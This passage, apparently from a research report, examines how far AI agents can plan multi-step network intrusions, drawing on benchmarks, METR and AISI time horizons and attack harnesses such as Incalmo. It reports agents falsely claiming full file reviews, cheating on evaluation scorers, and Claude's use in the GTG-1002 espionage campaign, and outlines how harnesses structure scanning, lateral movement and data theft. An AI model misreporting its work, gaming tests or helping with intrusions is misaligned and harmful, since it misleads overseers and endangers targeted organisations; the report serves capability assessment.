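There are signs of improvement. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to find the first error in records of agents' work. Models did worse on the longest records, but the performance of leading models generally fell less than that of small open ones, and a Gemini model was much steadier with reasoning than without it. However, finding an error in a finished record is easier than noticing one's own during a task. The perfect scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 on sliding-tile boards also show that some recent models can follow dozens of changes without a mistake,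 at least when every change is certain.

### Reporting success that did not occur

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit within each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

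The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

Newer models have not clearly reduced this failure. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 25%, so the stronger model had fewer incomplete reviews. But when a review was incomplete, more capable models were no more likely to admit it. OpenAI had tried to correct the same behaviour in its o3 model by giving it impossible tasks in training and rewarding it for admitting failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues designed only five scenarios, and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates may not hold for other work.

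How often agents wrongly claim success varies widely with the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared customer-service agents' closing messages with what had actually changed in the database. Among failed runs, agents claimed success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases, but in only 3% of telecoms cases, where a simulated customer could check the result. Advani cautions that one such setting cannot prove that the checking caused the lower rate.

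Some steps in an intrusion provide this kind of check, since a password either opens an account or does not. Other results are harder to verify, such as whether a copied database is the one the attacker wanted. False claims of success also occurred in GTG-1002, a real espionage campaign that used Claude.

The harness can also produce a false report. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 58 runs of Magentic-One. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

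### Persisting with a dead end

An agent may not change its approach even after clear feedback that a step has failed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its runs, and another did so in 28.9%. The second model also tended to reuse plans that had failed. The problem can also take less visible forms than repetition. In OdysseyArena, Gemini 3 Pro Preview settled too early on a poor strategy in 38 of its 47 failed runs and repeated invalid actions in 13.

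Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether agents stay on a dead end because they have already worked on it. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, and gave each agent 12 tool calls to find an answer. Some runs began with a record of ten fruitless search steps already in place. Others began with a neutral record of the same length and form, so length alone could not explain a difference.

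The dead-end record made seven of the nine models less likely to change strategy, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Qwen3-Next's likelihood fell by 63.5 points, and MiniMax M2.5's did not change. Describing the fruitless work as the agent's own or as somebody else's made no detectable difference. A person who persists out of pride might behave differently in those two cases, so the record's content is a more likely cause than anything like pride.

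The results do not show steady progress with newer models. Claude Opus 5 fell by 15 points, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 by 6.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol by 5. The seven models still changed strategy in more than 80% of runs, so the dead end hindered most of them without stopping them. The collections held at most 29 short documents, and a large network has far more places to get stuck.

### PlanBench-XL and tools that fail

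Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, tested several of these demands together. Their benchmark comes from a different group than the older PlanBench. It has 327 tasks in a simulated retail business and 1,665 tools, each of which turns one kind of information into another, such as an order number into a refund status. The agent cannot see the full set of tools, so it searches for them by describing what it has or needs, then works out which to use and in what order. Every task requires at least five different tool calls, and the agent has 100 turns.

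Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 63.1%. The other eight models solved less than 60%, including GPT-5.4 at 51.9%, and five of them solved less than 4%. The weaker models mostly searched forwards from the information they had to the actions it allowed. Models that also worked backwards from the goal tended to do better, which suggests that intermediate goals are important.

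The researchers then replaced some of the useful tools, always leaving at least one way to finish the task. Some replacements returned an error message, some did a different job, and some returned a wrong value without warning, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to about 30% when only one way was left, and to 11.4% when that way was the longest one.

Silent failures did the most damage. Agents never passed an error message into a later tool call, but in 55.9% of the cases where GPT-5.4 had called a silently failing tool, it passed the wrong value into a later call. Every call built on that value could run normally and still be useless. In the retry formula, these are failures that the agent does not notice, so it never makes the second attempt.

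Most failed runs began well, even when no tools were blocked. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took a step that led nowhere and never made progress again. In the failed runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before 78% of its unproductive calls. Forgetting these tools explains only part of the failure, because recent searches often returned a useful tool again after the agent had gone off course, and the agent still did not choose it.

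Giving the agents more time helped little. When an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task, but most models improved by less than five percentage points. When the models failed, GPT-5.4 usually gave up, although its instructions said that every task had a solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash more often submitted a wrong value, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching until its turns ran out.

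The benchmark covers one kind of business, and its tools are invented, so a model cannot use what it knows about common security software. Liu and colleagues did not test any Anthropic models, and their study predates GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 is a reason not to treat either score as the limit of what current models can do.

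## How long a task can a model finish on its own?

Longer tasks leave more room for error, so METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures how difficult a task it can manage, not how long it can keep running.

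### From timed people to a time horizon

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four-step procedure.

1. Skilled people attempt each task. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
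2. The model attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time, and METR scores the results automatically.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve uses the logarithm of that time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same increase as going from 10 hours to 20.
4. METR finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

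If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h, the 50% horizon, divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if b is 2, it is half. The 80% horizon is much shorter because success falls gradually with task length.

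### Which figure matters to an attacker

The success rate an attacker needs depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An attacker who searches a copy of a program for weaknesses on their own computer can fail many times without anyone noticing, so a 50% chance of success per attempt, or even a much lower one, may be enough. Inside a monitored network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to block the way in, so the 80% horizon is a better guide, and even 80% may be too low.

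Retrying also helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because a model may fail the same task every time. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its 50% horizon on an older set of tasks. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks it attempted in that range, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, three attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if every task gave it an independent 50% chance on each attempt. An attacker who will accept any victim can move on to another target when the model fails, but one who wants a particular organisation's records may be stuck with a task on which it always fails.

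### A fixed risk for every minute of work

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of how success falls with length, the constant-hazard model. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives the model a half-life:

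P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

If h is the 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32h. METR estimates a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the predicted horizon is about 103 minutes at 80% reliability and under five minutes at 99%.

The constant-hazard model is useful for rough conversions, but it does not fit the data closely. It implies that an AI system is equally likely to fail any two-hour task, but GPT-5 always solved some tasks of about that length and never solved others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Under a constant hazard, a 30-minute task would carry about 15 times the risk of failure of a 2-minute one. Fithian concludes that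 extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Results from real work also depart from the constant-hazard model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks estimated at two to four hours and 35% of those estimated at four to eight hours. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so the second figure should have been about 21%. In March the two figures were 23% and 13%, but the constant-hazard model predicts about 5% for the longer tasks.

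A likely explanation is that each group mixes tasks that suit the agent with tasks that don't. The agent completes most of the suitable ones even when they are long, which keeps its success rate on long tasks above the prediction. It fails the unsuitable ones even when they are short, so the 80% horizon is less than a third of the 50% horizon. In an attack, the kind of work can therefore matter as much as its length.

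### METR's readings

METR (2026) published most of the estimates below in January, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figure for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
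| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, so the January figures are approximate. They also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

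The doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's January estimates are 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, which correspond to growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. The 89-day estimate is based on the shortest period, and METR gave no uncertainty interval for it.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the trend in models' time horizons less than it affects the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The source is a blog post by a pseudonymous analyst, with mostly AI-written code. The analyst could not test the important possibility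 that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has few of them. In January only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model solves nearly everything, a few results on long tasks determine the estimate, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. A measurement above 16 hours is therefore good evidence that the tasks are too easy to establish a model's limit, but weak evidence of what that limit is.

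METR has since tried to measure longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, focuses on abilities useful for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks. It also says that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

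An intrusion requires both carrying out individual steps and choosing which ones are worth the time. Training can reward steps that have a clear result, but it is much harder to score whether an hour exploring one part of a network was well spent.

### AISI's cyber series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, keeps a separate series of time horizons for cybersecurity. In its tasks, a model must find and use weaknesses in self-contained target systems. AISI has timed people on just over a third of these tasks. It mainly reports the 80% horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

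In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The newer estimate implies that the horizon grows about sixfold in a year, rather than about threefold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models were also near the limit of what the test can measure. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

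AISI found a similar rate in METR's data. It calculated that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. The agreement makes the estimate more credible because the two organisations use different tasks, but both have very few tasks at the lengths where the newest models differ.

### What happens with a larger token budget

AISI limits each attempt in this series to 2.5 million tokens. The fixed limit makes older and newer models comparable, but AISI says it understates what the newest ones can do. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solves the sixth long task on every attempt too, and success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

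In its simulated network attacks, AISI has allowed models up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. It found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that, and that recent models gained the most from the extra tokens. AISI later showed that raising the limit on test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task, changes how capable agents appear, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast the leading models seem to be improving. If newer models make better use of extra tokens, a fixed limit will probably make progress look slower than it is.

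A time horizon therefore applies to a model with a particular token budget. An attacker chooses the budget according to what the target is worth, and a well-funded group has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. But more tokens will not make every attempt succeed, since further exploration in PlanBench-XL brought only small gains. Extra budget helps most when the agent can tell that it has not yet succeeded and still has something new to try.

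### Are the tasks too tidy?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He uses the records that OpenAI and Google published of their own agents' work in 2026 to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

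*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. METR says its own tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It also says that agents do worse on messy tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

METR replies that it never meant its figures to represent an experienced employee's day. The people it times are new to the project, much like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and need longer than someone who knows it well. Naam accepts that this could explain a gap of up to tenfold, but the gaps he reports are larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addressed a related worry, that software is a special case, by applying the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found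 similar exponential trends, although the horizons differed widely.

The comparison with a newcomer suits an intruder better than it suits an employee. Someone who has just broken into a network is also new to it, and many of an intruder's steps have a clear result. But an intrusion is otherwise closer to the messy work that Naam describes. Nobody has written a clear specification or checked that the task can be done, and a mistake can have lasting effects. Even within one company, success varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 does not mean that the model can hack successfully for half a day, and Naam's 16 minutes should not be applied to attacks either, because it comes from AI research.

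### Do the models cheat?

A model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search its records for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. METR also removed or rewrote some tasks in January, partly because they were easy to cheat on.

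Undetected cheating counts as success and makes the estimated time horizon too long. Counting every detected cheating run as a failure can make it too short, because the model might also have been able to solve the task without cheating.

The problem is especially awkward in cybersecurity, where the skill under test is getting into systems in ways their builders did not intend. An agent told to break into one machine might instead take the answer from the computer that runs the test. This does not show that it can attack the intended target, and a real company would not have a scoring computer. But the agent has found and used a weakness that the testers missed, which is much of what an intruder has to do.

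## How much of the planning is done by the software around the model?

Reports usually credit a test result to the model, although the software around it, called the harness, may have done part of the planning. In the simplest harness, the model writes every command itself. In a more elaborate one, the model specifies a larger step, such as gaining control of a particular machine, and the harness works out the exact commands, runs them, records the findings and returns a short result. The attack might look much the same in both cases, but the model makes far fewer of the decisions in the second.

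### What Incalmo takes off the model

In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025), Singer, Jain and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured the difference made by a harness called Incalmo. They first tested three models without it on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Each model had a command line, a computer with all the necessary attack tools, and the goal of stealing data or reaching certain machines. Claude Sonnet 3.5 stole one of 25 files on one network. No other model achieved any part of the goal.

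The researchers then sorted the commands that the models issued on two of the networks. Between 28% and 81% of the commands could not have helped on any route to the goal, and a further 9% to 32% were relevant but contained mistakes. Some mistakes were misleading, because a badly written scan could report no weaknesses on a vulnerable machine. Of the 235 commands that were relevant and correct, 229 only located machines.

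Incalmo sits between the model and the network, and its three parts address these problems.

| Part of Incalmo | What it does | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Task library | Carries out five high-level tasks: scan, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine, and copy data out | Choose a method and write correct commands |
| Record of the network | Stores the machines, weaknesses and access found so far | Remember earlier results |
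| Route finder | Searches the record for possible ways into a given machine | Work out which moves could lead there |

The route finder tries every combination of known machines and weaknesses, which is fast enough for networks of a few hundred machines. This is a version of the structural enumeration that Huang and colleagues found difficult for models.

One of the ten networks is a replica of the network at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company from which intruders stole data on about 147 million people in 2017. Singer and colleagues copied its layout, services and weaknesses from public reports of the breach. In one run, Sonnet 3.5 received the goal, a range of network addresses and 147 lines of instructions for using Incalmo. It queried the record of machines, which listed only its own. It then requested a scan of the address range, which Incalmo ran, adding two machines to the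 record. In later steps, the model likewise chose a machine to enter or search, and Incalmo determined how to do it. With Incalmo, an attack on the replica could copy the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

### Which parts made the difference

Singer and colleagues later expanded the test to 40 networks and compared Incalmo with the best earlier system they had tried, in which the model writes its own commands. They also removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. In the main comparison, each system had five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network.

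| Setup | Networks with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 with Incalmo | 37 of 40 |
| Sonnet 4 writing its own commands | 3 of 40 |
| Ten different models with Incalmo | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| The same models without the high-level tasks | 0 of 10 |
| The same models without access to the record and route finder | 1 to 5 fewer than with full Incalmo |
| Sonnet 3.5 with language models carrying out all five tasks | 0 of 3 |

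The definition of success is generous, because the model needs to obtain only one important machine or set of data in one of five attempts. Sonnet 4 with Incalmo succeeded on every attempt in 28 of the 40 networks, but it obtained everything of value in only nine, even with the results of all five attempts combined.

The most informative version is the one in the fourth row, where the models could choose from 19 ready-made actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular known weakness. They did not have to write the commands, but they still failed on every network. They lacked a way to combine those actions into a larger step, which is part of planning. Incalmo therefore does more than turn a model's ideas into commands, although Anthropic compared it to a translator.

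In the fifth row, the models had no direct access to the record or the route finder but still obtained something of value on several networks, so they could often choose a sensible next task themselves. However, the task library used both in the background, so a model could ask to move to another machine without knowing which weakness would get it there.

The models also made mistakes in the decisions Incalmo left to them. Some stopped after obtaining one set of data, although the route finder could have shown that more was within reach. In one run, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 broke into the same 15 web servers twice, which took an extra 35 minutes. On the three networks where Sonnet 4 failed, the attack needed one scan from outside and another from inside. Singer and colleagues think the model did not account for the possibility that the two scans could give different results.

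### Did the models plan the attacks alone?

Carnegie Mellon announced the results in a press release, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Demonstrate That LLMs Can Autonomously Plan and Execute Real-World Cyberattacks* (2025), which said that models could plan and carry out attacks "without human intervention". TechRadar repeated the claim in *AI LLMs are now so clever that they can independently plan and execute cyberattacks*.

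The claim is correct in that nobody helped during the attacks, but people chose the target and wrote the task library beforehand. The route finder identified the possible ways into a machine, the model chose which machine to attack next, and ordinary software carried out the steps. The model is a large part of the answer to only one of the four questions about autonomy, the one about the route. The press release describes the model as a strategist supported by other agents, but its headline omits this qualification.

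The researchers also designed some of Incalmo's tools with the test scenarios in mind, according to Anthropic, which noted that real networks would need new ones. All the attacks used known weaknesses, and nobody was defending the networks. Brian Singer, the lead researcher, said in an interview carried by CIO Dive that it was unclear how well Incalmo would work on other networks.

### What gets lost between planner and executor

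Incalmo's task library consists of conventional programs, which do the same thing every time. A harness can instead use one language model to plan and another to carry out the plan. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested this arrangement on a public training network for penetration testers. The network had five servers and used Microsoft's Active Directory, a common system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. The attack started inside the network, so the models did not have to gain initial access, and they were given a list of possible usernames.

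OpenAI's o1 was the planner. It kept a written list of tasks and findings, updated it after each task and chose the next one. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the executor. It had up to ten rounds to complete a task by writing and running commands. The harness then erased the executor's memory, so any information needed for later tasks had to go into the planner's list.

Happe and Cito ran the system six times for two hours each. Each run took over one to three user accounts, even though 35.9% of the executor's commands were invalid. If the executor had not been able to correct its mistakes, a task that needed five commands in a row would have succeeded only about 11% of the time. A clear error message was often enough for the executor to correct the command, and the planner could suggest a fix when the executor was stuck. Misleading error messages prevented these corrections. For example, some tools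 reported a network problem when the real cause was a wrong password.

The split between the two models caused a different kind of failure. For example, the executor would capture an encrypted password and report it, and the planner would add it to the list. The planner would then tell the executor to crack the password without including it in the instruction. The executor no longer had it, so it typically searched the computer for a saved copy or tried to capture it again. This wasted time even when it worked, and sometimes the task failed. The executor also had to relearn how to use the same tools on each new task because its memory did not carry over.

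In these failures, the planner had chosen a sensible next step and the executor might have been able to carry it out, but the message between them was incomplete. Such failures are easy to mistake for poor planning. A shared record like Incalmo's would probably have prevented the loss of information, although Happe and Cito point out that it would be harder to manage when several commands run at once.

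Other failures came from the planner. In every run, it got stuck on at least one approach and kept assigning the same task while other promising leads remained. A good harness also did not make up for a weaker planning model in early trials. When GPT-4o updated the plan in place of o1, it could not complete multi-step attacks.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the last row of the Incalmo table, where a system made entirely of language models failed on all three networks, because the two studies defined success differently. Happe and Cito counted one user account as a success, whereas Singer and colleagues required valuable data or control of an important machine, which usually takes a longer chain of steps.

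### The case that the harness decides

Some researchers expect the harness to determine which attackers are most dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

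The espionage group GTG-1002 scored 100 for risk. It used 30 attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of accounts with medium scores used a similar number and some low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because its harness let Claude link the stages of an attack together, and they expect harnesses to become the main difference between attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a harness in which Claude divided the attack into tasks and other copies of Claude carried them out.

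This is good evidence that counting techniques is a poor way to judge an attacker. It is weaker evidence about harnesses, because GTG-1002 is a single case and its score also reflects that it chose government targets and succeeded against them. All the accounts used Anthropic's models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much a different model would have mattered. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but their risk profiles were statistically indistinguishable from those of attackers who used only the chat interface. So if the harness made GTG-1002 unusual, the important part was what the group had built on top of Claude Code.

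### The case that stronger models need less help

Tests on the Incalmo networks suggest newer models can do some of the harness's work themselves. Sonnet 3.5 stole one file without Incalmo. According to Campus Technology's *LLMs Need a Translation Layer to Launch Complex Cyber Attacks*, Sonnet 3.7 later took 11 of 25 files on one network when given a specially written prompt. Sonnet 4, however, obtained only one file from the Equifax replica when it wrote its own commands.

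Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could steal all the simulated personal data in the Equifax replica with only a command line and standard tools. It also succeeded on a minority of the other networks. In Anthropic's comparison, Sonnet 3.5 misunderstood its situation on the replica and gave up, while Sonnet 4.5 carried out the whole attack, from surveying the network to stealing the data, in some of its attempts. The test conditions differed, so better prompts may explain part of the improvement. Public descriptions of the breach could also have helped, although older models had access to many of them and still failed.

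AISI's tests in 2026 used a fairly plain harness. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the one for The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, as a standard agent with ordinary penetration-testing tools and some additional cyber tools. When the record of a run became too long, the harness shortened it so the agent could continue. The description mentions no route finder or library of high-level tasks. The extra tools may have made the attack somewhat easier, but the model seems to have done most of the planning that Incalmo did for Sonnet 4.

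### Evidence that would separate the two

A fair test would run several generations of models on the same networks, each with a plain harness and an elaborate one, and with the same token budget. The useful figure is the gain from the harness:

gain = success rate with the elaborate harness − success rate with the plain one

For Sonnet 4 on the 40 networks, the elaborate harness raises the success rate from 7.5% to 92.5%, a gain of 85 percentage points. If stronger models need less help, the gain should shrink from one generation to the next. But this test only works if the networks are hard enough. Once the elaborate harness succeeds nearly every time, any improvement in the plain setup reduces the gain, even if a good harness would still be essential on a harder network.

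One further comparison would replace the model with a simple program that requests Incalmo's tasks in a fixed order. If the program did nearly as well, most of the success would be due to the harness. Another would use networks that the harness's designers have never seen. If the harness still improved results greatly, that would mean it supports planning in general. An improvement only on familiar networks would suggest that the designers had already solved part of the problem.

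A model can also add to its harness during an attack. Happe and Cito's executor installed missing tools and wrote small programs, and models using Incalmo could write code that combined several of Incalmo's functions. A model that can build the software it needs gets the benefits of a harness without relying on a person to supply one.

### Why an attacker needs only the combination

An attacker can succeed without knowing whether the model or the harness did the planning. Haiku 3.5 stole data from every database in the Equifax replica with Incalmo, while Sonnet 4, a larger and newer model, got one file without it. Restricting access to the strongest models therefore gives limited protection if a weaker one works well enough with a good harness. Harnesses are also easy to share, and Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code. Their attempts cost at most about $15 each in model fees. Testing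 a model with a plain harness shows what it can do with little help, but can underestimate what an attacker could achieve with it.

Whether the model or the software around it does the planning still affects which targets are at risk. Incalmo can use only the weaknesses and methods that someone has programmed into it, and an early version had only five ways of exploiting a weakness. If an organisation has fixed all the weaknesses Incalmo can exploit, an attacker must either write new tools or rely on the model to find another way in.

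## How far do models get in simulated attacks with a built-in route?

In February 2026 no model had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. By May, one model was finishing it in six out of ten attempts. AISI runs this test in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. The range's builders included a planted route, a chain of weaknesses leading from the attacker's starting point to the goal. Because this route exists, a failed attempt must be due to the model, its harness or its token budget.

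### AISI's two ranges

The network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with a connection to the network but no username or password. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. AISI scores each run by how many of the 32 steps the model completes.

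Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The attacker also has to get through ordinary IT systems. Cooling Tower has fewer steps than the other range, but it has been harder for models to finish.

Both attacks begin after initial access, and AISI explicitly tells the model to attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that the model learns whether it has completed the whole attack but gets no feedback on partial progress.

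Telling an agent whether it has finished keeps it from stopping early because it wrongly believes it has succeeded. AISI ran its cyber tests only with this feedback, so how much it helped there is unknown. In the same study, feedback significantly improved results on academic questions and software repairs, but made no significant difference on TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks are probably closer to hacking.

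AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models released up to February 2026, estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours. AISI's posts from April onwards give 20 hours, without a reason for the change.

The steps also vary in length. The best run in the earlier study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that these made up only about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work, or 43%. If the model took the steps in order, the first 22 would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average and the last ten about 48, so a model that completed half the steps would have done well under half the work.

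### Results on the two ranges

AISI's earlier study compared seven models released over 18 months. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development.

The most recent figures come from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models together with AISI. By August, four models that their developers keep private had finished The Last Ones, and one downloadable model had finished it in one of ten attempts.

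| Range | Model and test | Average steps | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 1.7 of 32 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million tokens | 9.8 of 32 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens | 16 of 32 | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first test | – | 2 of 10 |
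| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Strongest US models, by August 2026 | 28.5 of 32 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newest models up to February 2026 | 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | – | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |

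Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65% after three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% after six. GPT-5.5's rise from two successes to three could easily be luck. The improvement in Mythos Preview is more credible, because the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

### What a larger token budget adds

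In AISI's earlier study, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no special technical skill for this. A 59% increase would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, which is close to the average of 16 that AISI reported in April.

An agent normally rereads its recent record before each action, which uses much of its token budget. If that record is 100,000 tokens long, a budget of 100 million tokens allows about 1,000 actions.

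AISI found that progress was roughly log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

average steps ≈ a + k × log₁₀(tokens)

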